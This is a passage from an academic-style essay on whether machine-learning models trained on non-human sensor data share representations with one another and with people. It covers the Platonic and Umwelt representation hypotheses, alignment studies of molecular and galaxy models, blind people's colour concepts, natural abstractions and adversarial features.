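Uexküll would not have granted an Umwelt to any of these models, because he thought only a living subject that perceives and acts has one. Feiten explains that Uexküll came to reject the view of organisms as complicated machines partly because of Hans Driesch's discovery that half of an early sea urchin embryo can grow into a whole animal. Uexküll even attributed the human experience of space to a sense of movement, which comes from the semicircular canals in the inner ear.

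In *Technology in Umwelt Theory*, Hayanagi (2026) argues that an organism's body forms itself from within, and that the body's cycles of perception and action then create its Umwelt. In this account, a machine has no such cycle of its own, but extends the cycle of the person who uses it, as a telescope does.

By contrast, *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* treats artificial networks as having Umwelten. It names the capacity to act as one of the things that shape an organism's Umwelt, but none of the constraints it lists for networks involves action. Its use of the term is still reasonable for comparing what different networks represent.

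The mathematical definition in *The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent* is stricter because it leaves out anything the agent cannot influence. By that standard, a passively trained model has no Umwelt during training. Even if prediction counts as a kind of action, a model that predicts the next second of a pump's noise has no effect on the pump, whereas a tick that drops from its twig changes what it senses next.

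V-JEPA 2 gains an Umwelt under this definition when engineers connect it to a robot arm. The network that processes the images stays the same, so its embedding of any given image does not change. Whether a trained model has an Umwelt in this sense is therefore a poor guide to how it groups things.

Gibson defined a species' niche as a set of affordances. He warned against confusing this niche with a private world, and insisted that all animals live in the same world. On this view, a vibration sensor and a person with a hand on a pump's casing would be picking up different information about the same pump.

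Hayanagi's approach draws attention to the people around the model. Suppose a satellite model marks a group of dying spruces and a forester has them felled. The next satellite image will show bare ground, so the model's output will have changed its later input. This loop takes months and depends on a person to cut down the trees. For Hayanagi, the model has extended the forester's Umwelt.

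## Whether models with different inputs converge

*Representational alignment* is the degree to which two systems treat the same items as similar. If a model trained on vibration readings and one trained on photographs treated the same pumps as similar, that would suggest that the pumps influence what the models learn more than the instruments do. Two hypotheses explain alignment differently and lead to different expectations about non-human data.

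### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that neural networks with different objectives and training data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows on a wall. On this view, training data are the shadows, and better models recover more of the reality that casts them.

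"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models and found that those that solved more tasks were more alike in how they represented images. It then gave language models captions from Wikipedia and vision models the matching pictures. The better a language model predicted text, the more closely the similarities between its representations of the captions matched the similarities between the vision models' representations of the pictures.

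Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons for this convergence: fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend towards simple solutions.

They also give a mathematical argument about an idealised world of separate events, in which every event produces its own distinct reading in every sensor. Some models learn by judging whether two readings came from nearby moments. With ideal training, the similarity between the embeddings of readings a and b is, apart from a constant,

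similarity(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

where P(a, b) is the probability that both occur close together. Suppose that a barrier closes in 10% of short time windows, a train passes in 10%, and both happen in 5%. They coincide five times as often as they would by chance, so the similarity is log 5, or about 1.6. A camera and a microphone that each registered every event distinctly would record the same frequencies, so a model trained on either would arrive at 1.6.

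Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their argument strictly holds only if sensors miss nothing, and real sensors do miss things. Two models cannot converge if they receive fundamentally different information. For example, a caption cannot convey everything about watching an eclipse, and it is not easy to express "I believe in the freedom of speech" in a picture. They therefore suggest a weaker version, in which the information their inputs share limits how far two models can align. In a preliminary test, more detailed captions did align better with pictures. The hypothesis also covers only systems that have to do many tasks, since a narrow system may do well with a shortcut.

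### The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis

*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* argues that systems develop similar representations where they face similar constraints, such as their sensors, training data and objectives. Some systems should therefore share some representations, without all systems converging on a single best one. A network that recognises dog breeds and one that detects tumours use different image features, and neither has a worse model of the world. The hypothesis allows for a few universal representations, such as that of a solid obstacle, which sonar, sight and whiskers can all detect.

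Its main objection to the evidence for the Platonic hypothesis is that nearly all of it comes from models built around people. People took the photographs, named the objects in them and chose training objectives that suit human tasks. Many network designs also borrow ideas from human vision. The models may be alike because they are all human-centred. Huh and colleagues raise a similar worry about their own field, where researchers often aim for human-like systems.

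The two explanations are hard to separate, as work on colour shows. Huh and colleagues found that learning which colours occur together in text, or in photographs, gives roughly the same arrangement of colours as human perception. They take this as a small confirmation of their theory. But cameras imitate human cones and people wrote the text, so the Umwelt hypothesis would also predict this result.

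### Nearest neighbours in a set of five

Huh and colleagues measured alignment with *mutual nearest neighbours*. For each item, they listed the k closest items in each of two models' embeddings and calculated the share that appeared in both lists. The score is the average share over all items.

The following embeddings are invented and have only one number each. One model learned from colour photographs and the other from near-infrared measurements.

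| Surface | Photograph model | Infrared model |
|---|---|---|
| Leaf | 1 | 1 |
| Grass | 2 | 2 |
| Green paint | 4 | 8 |
| Soil | 8 | 7 |
| Brick | 11 | 10 |

With k = 2, the leaf's nearest neighbours are grass and green paint in the photograph model, and grass and soil in the infrared model. The lists share one of their two items, so the leaf scores 0.5. Grass also scores 0.5. Soil and brick each score 1 because each has the same neighbours in both models. Green paint scores 0 because its neighbours are leaf and grass in the photograph model, and soil and brick in the infrared model. The average of the five scores is 0.6.

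That is weaker agreement than it sounds, because two unrelated models would score k/(n − 1) on average, where n is the number of items. Here that is 2/4, or 0.5. In the comparison of captions and pictures, k was 10 and there were about a thousand items, so chance was about 0.01. The highest score was 0.16, well above chance but far from the maximum of 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the shortfall is noise or real disagreement.

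The average of 0.6 also hides the models' complete disagreement about green paint. And the measure ignores distance. If the infrared model moved both plants a thousand units away from everything else, the lists and the score would stay the same. Other measures first fit a mapping from one model's embeddings to the other's, and *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* warns that a flexible mapping can make quite different systems look alike.

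### Neighbours without distances

Some measures, such as the commonly used *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), compare the whole pattern of similarities instead of just the neighbours. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that CKA tends to give larger models higher scores even when their embeddings are unrelated. One reason is that longer embeddings raise the score by chance. Another is that researchers usually report the best-matching pair of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs to choose from.

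To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled which caption went with which picture and measured how high the scores got by chance. After the correction, the correlation between vision-language CKA scores and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour scores stayed near 0.85. They therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, weaker than the Platonic one, in which models converge on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them.

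The correction may also have removed some real convergence. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the drop can come from correcting the best score over all layers. When they compared only middle layers, or only last layers, the trend in CKA with language-model size kept its direction after correction. They consider global convergence an open question.

Better similarity measures would not settle what the models represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity scores cannot solve what philosophers call the disjunction problem. For example, if every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, two models may group the same pictures together whether they represent "cow" or "cow or grassy field", so their similarity score would be equally high in both cases.

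### Models of molecules and materials

Models of matter are a better test of convergence outside human-centred data, because nobody can sense how atoms are arranged in a crystal. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang et al., 2025) compared 59 models. Some take the three-dimensional positions of atoms as input, some take a text code for a molecule's bonds, and others take a protein's sequence or structure. The study also included a few general language models.

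Molecular models that used text codes agreed with those that used atomic positions more closely than language models had agreed with vision models in earlier work. This fits the idea that the amount of information the inputs share limits how closely models align. The molecules were small and close to their lowest-energy shapes, so a list of bonds contained most of the relevant information about where the atoms were. Alignment between protein models that used sequences and those that used structures was almost twice as strong as in the best cases for small molecules.

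Many of the models were *interatomic potentials*, which predict a structure's energy and the forces on its atoms much faster than a quantum-mechanical calculation. The more accurate a potential was, the more its embeddings resembled those of the best one, UMA Medium. Shared data may explain part of this trend, because UMA and many of the others were trained on OMat24, the same collection of materials used in the test. Training on it would tend to make a model both more accurate and more like UMA. However, the trend also appeared among models that had the same design and training data but different sizes.

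On familiar materials, training data influenced the embeddings more than network design did. Models with different designs that had all trained on OMat24 were more alike than models that shared a design but had different training data. The MACE-OFF family, which was trained on small molecules, predicted their energies well but aligned poorly with other accurate models. Edamadaka and colleagues think MACE-OFF is stuck in a local optimum, because a better-aligned family did much better on a more varied set of molecules. A supporter of the Umwelt hypothesis could instead call it a good solution for a narrower niche.

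Nearly all the models, however, performed badly on large molecules unlike the materials that most of the potentials had trained on, and their embeddings contained much the same incomplete information. By a global measure, the embeddings were *more* alike for these molecules than for familiar materials, though they matched less in which molecules were close neighbours. High alignment is evidence of a good representation only if the models also perform well.

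Two workshop versions of the study made weaker claims about convergence than the full paper. The version with 49 models reported only "some hint" of convergence on a best representation, and the one with roughly 50 models described the alignment between different kinds of input as modest for molecules and materials. All three papers concluded that the models were still limited by their training data.

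### Seven interatomic potentials, and four

A second study, Li and Walsh's *Platonic representation of foundation machine learning interatomic potentials* (2025; journal version 2026), compared seven models, all of them interatomic potentials. Each model has its own coordinate system, so Li and Walsh chose a set of reference atoms as "anchors" and described every other atom relative to these. This is like comparing two maps with different grids by measuring how far each village is from the same few church towers.

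Kakar reports in *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials* that the models organised atoms in very similar ways in this shared space and preserved the trends of the periodic table. The researchers could also stitch together parts of different models' representations. The review *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (2026) describes using the shared space to screen new structures. A structure that lies far from the space is probably unlike anything in the models' training data, but this check is rough and has not been proven to measure uncertainty.

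The periodic trends are weaker evidence than they may seem. *Out-of-training properties in frozen interatomic potential embeddings are decodable* (2026) points out, in its comparison of two potentials, that such models receive each atom's atomic number as input. Some of the models' agreement may therefore come from the periodic table rather than from anything they learned.

Chorna, Tisi and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the latent features of universal machine-learning interatomic potentials*, reached almost the opposite conclusion after comparing four potentials. They tried to reconstruct each model's embeddings from another's, using a weighted sum. The average error was 0.66, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is usually the worst. An error of that size leaves about 44% of the variation unexplained (0.66² ≈ 0.44). When they fitted a separate mapping to each small neighbourhood of atoms,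 the average error fell to 0.37, or about 14% unexplained.

Chorna and colleagues did not find this surprising, because predicting energies puts few limits on what else a model represents. One number in the embedding could encode the energy while hundreds of others encoded unrelated details. Versions of a single design trained on different datasets were much more alike, with an average error of 0.31.

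The two studies can both be right. Li and Walsh compared the overall arrangement of atoms, while Chorna and colleagues tested whether one model's embeddings contain everything in another's. Two models can arrange atoms in much the same way even if each contains information the other lacks. For anyone looking for new categories, the information the models don't share may be just as interesting as what they do.

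These models' training data is also closer to human-centred data than it first appears, because people calculated the energies in it using approximate quantum theory. Most of the materials models used variants of the same approximation. The models may agree partly because they learned from the same human theory, as networks trained on simulated jets do.

### Models of galaxies

Astronomers often observe the same galaxy with several instruments, which makes it possible to compare models that take very different inputs. *The Platonic Universe*, a 2025 workshop paper by Duraphe, Smith and colleagues, measured alignment between models using only nearest neighbours and found that it generally rose with model size. Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues expanded the work into a 2026 paper that compares alignment with known physical properties.

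Researchers tested eleven families of models on visible-light images, infrared images from the James Webb Space Telescope, and spectra. They also trained probes to read three properties from the embeddings of 45,000 galaxies: the mass of a galaxy's stars, how fast it forms stars relative to its mass, and its redshift, which indicates how far away it is. Probes generally did better on larger models. The correlation between model size and probe performance was 0.51 for the infrared images and 0.59 for the visible-light images.

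Models whose embeddings contained more of this physics also agreed more about which galaxies were neighbours. This was true within families, between different designs and between instruments. CKA, with the correction from Gröger and colleagues, showed almost no such trend, so the results support the Aristotelian version of the hypothesis. In 21 pairs of models, the team removed the embedding directions that the probes had used. Alignment fell in every pair, but not when they removed random directions. The known physical properties therefore seem to contribute to the agreement.

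Borrell and colleagues consider the match between images and spectra especially strong evidence because the two share almost no low-level statistics. But they share one simple cue, colour. A galaxy that looks red in a picture has a spectrum that is brighter towards the red end, and colour is related to star formation and redshift. Repeating the test on galaxies of the same colour would show how much of the alignment depends on colour.

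The DINOv3 family was an exception. Its smaller models were trained to imitate a single large network. As they increased in size, they became more like that network and less like the other families, although their embeddings contained at least as much physics. Nearest-neighbour alignment rose with size in 60 of 96 comparisons across all families, but in only 9 of 27 for DINOv3, compared with 51 of 69 for the others. After seeing this result, the researchers left DINOv3 out of their later alignment tests, which probably makes the overall trend look more consistent than it is.

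Most of these models had learned from everyday photographs or text, and the researchers converted the infrared data into ordinary three-colour images for them. The study therefore mainly tested human-centred models on non-human data. It included one model trained on galaxy images and another trained on spectra, but these cover only a few of the constraints a model could have.

The evidence from particle physics is even more preliminary. The five top-quark taggers all represented jet mass well, but they all learned from simulated jets with human labels, so either hypothesis could explain the result.

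### Results that would separate the hypotheses

Most of the findings fit both hypotheses. Under either one, alignment can rise as models get better at the same task, and models with different information can remain different. The importance of training data favours the Umwelt hypothesis, but not decisively, because Huh and colleagues expect convergence only with plentiful, varied data and many tasks. Most interatomic potentials have limited data and one main task.

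The hypotheses differ most clearly about what should happen as capable models improve. If the Platonic hypothesis is right, the remaining differences between models are mostly errors and should shrink. The Umwelt hypothesis implies that some differences will persist and that one could predict them from the models' objectives, designs or data. DINOv3 is a small example of this, because its models became more like the network they had learned to imitate.

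A direct test would use data from one scientific instrument, so that all the models had the same information. Researchers would train models of increasing size on each of several broad objectives. As a baseline, they would measure how much two copies of the same model differ when training starts from different random values. If the differences between models with different objectives shrank to that baseline as the models grew, this would be strong evidence for the Platonic hypothesis. If the differences levelled off well above it, and models with similar objectives formed clusters, the Umwelt hypothesis would be the better explanation.

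*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* suggests that a huge model might contain many Umwelten, each in a different part of its embeddings. Supporters could use this to explain an unfavourable result, but they would need to state in advance how separate those parts should be, since otherwise almost any result could fit the hypothesis.

Neither hypothesis implies that models which agree with each other also agree with people. Two models trained on infrared data could both group green paint with soil and brick, while a person would group it with leaves. Physicists already know the reason for this grouping, but two models could also agree on one that no science has described.

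Researchers could use Borrell and colleagues' method to look for an unknown property that two models both encode, even though they were trained on data from different instruments. They would remove every known physical property from both models' embeddings, then ask astronomers to examine the galaxies that both models still placed together.

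## Whether new sensory access gives new concepts

Models trained on unfamiliar data may well group things in ways that no science has described. It is a much bigger claim that people could never learn those groupings. One can set out the case for such alien concepts in four steps:

1. A different sensor registers different distinctions.
2. Efficient categories follow the distinctions that a system's sensors register.
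3. A concept depends on the sensory input behind it.
4. People who lack the sensor therefore cannot acquire the concept.

The first two steps could show at most that the model has a new category. The conclusion about people depends on the third step.

### From distinctions to categories

Step one is hard to dispute for a single reading, since a leaf and a patch of green paint can produce the same camera response even if they reflect different spectra. But a whole scene usually contains other clues, such as the shape of the leaf or the fence under the paint. A different sensor may also detect the same thing. An elephantnose fish, for example, can recognise a cuboid by its electric sense or by sight.

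The best argument that new sensory access gives new concepts starts from limited memory. A system that cannot store every difference between its inputs does best to group the inputs it can treat alike and keep the differences that help it predict. A new sensor changes which differences are available, so it should also change the categories the system forms.

However, which differences are worth keeping also depends on the system's task. Two networks trained on the same photographs divided hues differently because they had different tasks. People with the same kind of eyes can also divide colours differently. *Categorical color perception shown in a cross‐lingual comparison of visual* (2025) describes an earlier study by Roberson and colleagues of speakers of Otjihimba, a language that then had five basic colour terms and used one word for both blue and green. The speakers showed categorical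 perception at the boundaries between their own colour terms, but not between blue and green. They may have silently named the colours to remember them, so the effect may come from words rather than vision. In either case, the sensor did not determine the categories. A new sensor makes new categories possible, but step two is too strong as it stands.

### Colour without sight

The idea that new sensory access gives new concepts has a long history. David Hume held that all simple ideas are copies of earlier sensory impressions, which implies that someone born blind can have no idea of colour. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* recounts John Locke's story of a blind man who thought that scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet.

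Kim, Aheimer, Manrara and Bedny (2021) tested what blind people know about colour by comparing 20 adults who were blind from birth with 19 sighted adults. In the first experiment, participants named a common colour for each of 30 objects. Blind people agreed with each other much less than sighted people did. Barratt's *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (2021) reports that only half of the blind participants said bananas are yellow.

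The groups' answers were more alike when they reasoned about colour. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how likely two objects of the same kind were to have the same colour. Both groups gave high ratings to natural things, such as two lemons, and to artefacts whose colour has a function, such as two stop signs. They gave lower ratings to artefacts such as cars, whose colour doesn't affect how they work.

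Participants could have picked up facts about lemons and cars from conversation, so the second experiment used invented objects from an imaginary island, including a green gem that supplied power. Blind and sighted participants again made the same distinctions. Blind people had separated natural things from ordinary artefacts slightly less than sighted people did when the objects were real. The researchers found no significant difference of this kind for the invented objects, though with only 39 participants they could have missed a small one.

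In the third experiment, participants explained why things have their colours. Barratt reports that, for natural objects, about a third of each group said they just are that way, and a similar share described a process such as photosynthesis. For things like stop signs, about half of each group mentioned convention and a quarter mentioned visibility. The blind participants lacked many individual facts about colour, but they understood what colours depend on and could apply this to objects they had never heard of.

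In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) measured the remaining gap between blind and sighted people's judgements. They asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours 60 artefacts were likely to have. The artefacts came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual. Blind people's answers had an average correlation of 0.59 with the mean answers of a separate sighted group, compared with 0.72 for sighted people's. Both groups gave more colours to objects that benefit from being colourful. Hauptman and colleagues suggest that sighted people also draw on memories of particular objects, which could explain why they agree with each other more.

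Other results suggest that colour plays a different role in blind people's thinking. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* reports that blind people did not use colour when asked to sort fruit and vegetables into groups. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* describes a brain-imaging study in which similarity between colours showed up in the visual cortex of sighted people but in language-related regions in blind people.

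Even so, people can learn how colours relate to each other without seeing the relations. Shepard and Cooper (1992) found that colour-blind people arranged colour words in the usual colour wheel, although their judgements of how colours looked did not form one. Step three is plausible if having the concept of red includes recognising red things by sight, but false if it means knowing what red things have in common and being able to reason about them.

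A defender of step three could reply that blind people borrow their colour concepts from sighted speakers, and that nobody speaks the language of an infrared model. In *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, Freiesleben and König (2023) doubt that people will ever understand what models use as concepts, because people share concepts partly out of a need to communicate, and training most networks has not required communication. This is a good reason to expect translation to be difficult. But if blind people need sighted speakers, they need them as a source of information about colour, and such a source doesn't have to be a sense. Researchers can get examples from a model, change its inputs and check its predictions, which gives them some of what a blind person gets from conversation.

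### Mary's room

The philosopher Frank Jackson's 1982 thought experiment about Mary seems to support step three. Mary is a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She has learned every physical fact about light, eyes and brains, but has never seen colour. Jackson argued that when she leaves the room and sees something red, she learns what it is like to see red. Because she already knew all the physical facts, he concluded that some facts are not physical.

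David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow replied that Mary gains the ability to imagine red, remember it and recognise it by sight, but doesn't learn a new fact. Earl Conee proposed that she becomes acquainted with red, much as one can meet a person one already knows everything about. Jackson later gave up his argument.

Brian Loar gave a different reply, which is closer to step three. He argued that Mary gains a new *concept* of a fact she already knew. Before she saw red, she could think of the experience only as a certain brain state. Now she can also think of it by how it feels, using a concept that nobody can have without the experience. If Loar is right, at least some concepts depend on a sense.

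However, this does not help the argument for alien machine concepts. Inside her room, Mary could already sort tomatoes from limes with a spectrometer and predict which objects other people would call red, so she could group red things before she had experienced the color. A concept of Loar's kind that only a model could have would require the model to have experiences. Whether it has experiences, like Nagel's question about bats, is a separate issue from how it sorts things.

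### Concepts of things nobody senses

Physics has many concepts of things that humans cannot sense. Wolfgang Pauli proposed the neutrino in 1930 because some energy seemed to disappear when certain atomic nuclei decayed. Physicists had a useful concept of the particle for 26 years before Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines detected it with instruments in 1956.

A follower of Hume could say that the neutrino is a complex idea, built from simpler ones that come from ordinary experience, such as energy, motion and number. An alien concept might be simple, so people couldn't build it from ideas they already have. But a model trained on instrument data receives numbers and computes combinations of them, which may be very complicated but are made of parts that people already understand.

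The philosopher Paul Churchland went further in *Scientific Realism and the Plasticity of Mind* (1979), arguing that people could learn to perceive the world in terms of a scientific theory. Someone who had grown up with physics might watch a sunset and directly observe the light shifting towards longer wavelengths. He also pointed out that trained musicians can hear the separate notes in a chord that other people hear as one sound.

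Jerry Fodor objected that knowledge often fails to change perception. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines with arrowheads at their ends look unequal, even to someone who has just measured them and found them equal. Both philosophers could be right, because training may change what people notice without removing every illusion. Analysts who work with satellite images, for example, often display near-infrared as red, and with practice can recognise healthy vegetation at a glance. They still see ordinary red, but they use it to apply a concept based on light they can't see.

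Paul Humphreys gave a better reason to think that some machine knowledge will stay out of people's reach. In *Extending Ourselves* (2004), he argued that computers are taking science beyond what people can do or follow themselves. He later called a computation *epistemically opaque* to a person who does not know all the steps that matter to its result. Some computations may be opaque to everyone because no human could follow that many steps. This supports a conclusion like that of the four-step argument without using any of that argument's steps. A model trained on ordinary text can be just as opaque as one trained on infrared data.

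### Information that many sensors can reach

The researcher John Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* gives a reason to expect different minds to share concepts. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* states it in two parts. First, the information about a system that is relevant far away from it is much simpler than the system itself, and everyday human concepts usually describe this summary. Second, many kinds of mind will learn roughly the same summaries. For example, a gas consists of vast numbers of moving molecules, but its temperature, pressure and volume are enough to predict most of its effects on other things. Because such information affects many places, many different sensors can detect it.

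Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a precise result about when concepts are sure to translate. They consider two agents who make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different *latents*, or hidden variables. Each agent's latent has to account for everything that links the observations. This condition is called *mediation*:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

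It means that once an agent knows the latent Λ, either observation gives no further information about the other. The second condition, *redundancy*, is that each observation is enough to work out the latent:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A latent that meets both conditions is *natural*. If one agent's latent is natural, the theorem guarantees that it can be calculated from the other agent's latent, whatever that latent is, because the other agent's latent must also capture everything the two observations have in common. Only natural latents have this guarantee. The result holds approximately when the conditions do.

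Suppose a camera records an object's shape and colour, a sonar records its shape and whether it is hollow, and these three properties vary independently. Shape is then a natural latent, because either instrument reveals it and, once it is known, the camera gives no further information about the sonar reading. Anyone who can explain why the two readings are correlated must represent shape in some form. The theorem doesn't guarantee this for colour, which only the camera records, or for hollowness, which only the sonar records.

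Dolphins can match shapes between sonar and sight, but only sonar reveals the thickness of a cylinder's wall. The natural abstraction argument works well for information that both senses provide, but it leaves out information that only one provides, which is where one would look for an alien concept.

But the two observations can also be readings from the same instrument at different times. A hollow cylinder is still hollow at the next sonar pulse. If the sonar's errors vary independently from pulse to pulse, hollowness becomes part of the natural latent shared by the two readings. The theorem's guarantee then covers hollowness too, for people who have the recordings and predict them as well as the model does. The guarantee doesn't cover information that appears only once or that people have no instrument to record, though translation may still be possible in those cases.

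The natural abstraction hypothesis also allows minds to lack each other's concepts for reasons unrelated to their senses. A reply in the discussion of *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* gives the example of an alien that observes the Earth but cares about nothing on its surface. It would probably have no concept of a tree, just like an alien that had never observed the Earth. The Platonic and Umwelt hypotheses, which concern how far models converge, disagree partly about how common such differences will be.

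### Unfamiliar features in ordinary photographs

A model can use patterns that people ignore without having a new sensor. A change too small for people to notice can make a network misclassify a photograph, for example by labelling a panda as a gibbon. Such altered images are called *adversarial examples*, and many researchers used to regard them as mere malfunctions.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks often respond to real patterns. They defined a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. If the label y is +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, the feature is *useful* when the average of y × f(x) is above zero. It is *robust* if the average stays above zero even after someone makes the worst possible small change to every image.

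Suppose two features have an average of 0.5. If a small change can lower the first by at most 0.1, its worst-case average is 0.4, so it is robust. If a small change can lower the second by 0.8, its worst-case average is −0.3. The two are equally useful on ordinary photographs, so a network can learn to use either, but an attacker can exploit the second to cause errors.

To test whether such non-robust features carry information, Ilyas and colleagues made a training set that looks mislabelled. They slightly altered each picture so that an existing network would put it in a different class, then labelled it with that class, so a picture that people would call a dog might be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these pictures correctly classified about 63% of unaltered photographs, compared with the 10% expected from guessing among the ten classes.

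In a harder version, each class always received the same wrong label, so a network that relied on what people could see in the pictures would learn the wrong answers. The new network still scored about 44%. It must have used the tiny alterations to learn patterns that also occur in real photographs.

Later work complicates this picture:

- *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many non-robust features are entangled with robust ones. They respond to small patterns that look meaningless alone but tend to occur with things people recognise, so they may be easier to interpret than they seem.
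- *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports that non-robust features taken from ordinary classifiers were of little use to networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in hidden parts of images. They may be shortcuts that suit one kind of training.
- *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular network and reveal nothing about the data.

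These features are evidence that networks can use cues people don't use, but the features help predict familiar categories, such as dog and cat. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner asks whether people would use the features in their own categories if they could recognise them. People might not, if the features come from how cameras and networks process images rather than from the animals. But artefacts can also be useful. For example, astronomers measure how fast a star is moving from the Doppler shift, which changes the apparent colour of its light.

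Such features may be common, though probes would miss them. Freiesleben (2023) speculates in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* that the useful predictive concepts people don't use probably far outnumber the ones they do.

### What the argument establishes

Calling a concept alien could mean that people cannot sense what it is about, have no word for it yet, would need too much effort to state it, or cannot state it at all. The four-step argument supports some of these claims much more strongly than others.

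Step one of the argument shows that a model can use differences people cannot sense, such as those in infrared light, magnetic fields and the bases of DNA. People already have concepts of all these things, so being unable to sense them does not stop people from learning more about them.

The argument also makes it plausible that some models have groupings that have no word yet, because new distinctions make new categories possible. But it can't show that any particular model has one. People can also easily coin a word for a new grouping, and the link between DNA fragment length and Alzheimer's needed no new word. By Freiesleben's definition, a concept becomes human as soon as one person uses it and can communicate about it.

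People with the same senses can still have to work hard to learn each other's concepts. A commenter on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* describes how traditional Polynesian navigators track a third "reference" island against the stars as they sail between two others. Some Western anthropologists thought it was an emergency refuge, although the island was sometimes imaginary. The navigators had great difficulty with Western maps. The two groups had different concepts because they used different methods and tools, and outsiders eventually worked out what the reference island was for.

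Some groupings may take too long to describe in full. Reading Evo 2's 40 billion parameters aloud at one per second would take nearly 1,300 years. If one of its features had no shorter description, nobody could learn the whole rule, but people might still be able to use the concept. A reply in the same online discussion points out that the typical DNA sequence of a tree is far too long for anyone to hold in mind, yet biologists can refer to it, study it and predict things from it. The difficulty comes from the length of the description, as Humphreys's work would suggest, and a model with familiar inputs could have the same problem.

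The argument does not support the claim that a concept cannot be stated at all. A trained network's parameters, together with the rules for using them, specify exactly when each of its features is active. Copying out billions of multiplications is not the same as understanding a concept, but the obstacle would then be the length of the statement, and failing to find a shorter one does not prove that none exists.
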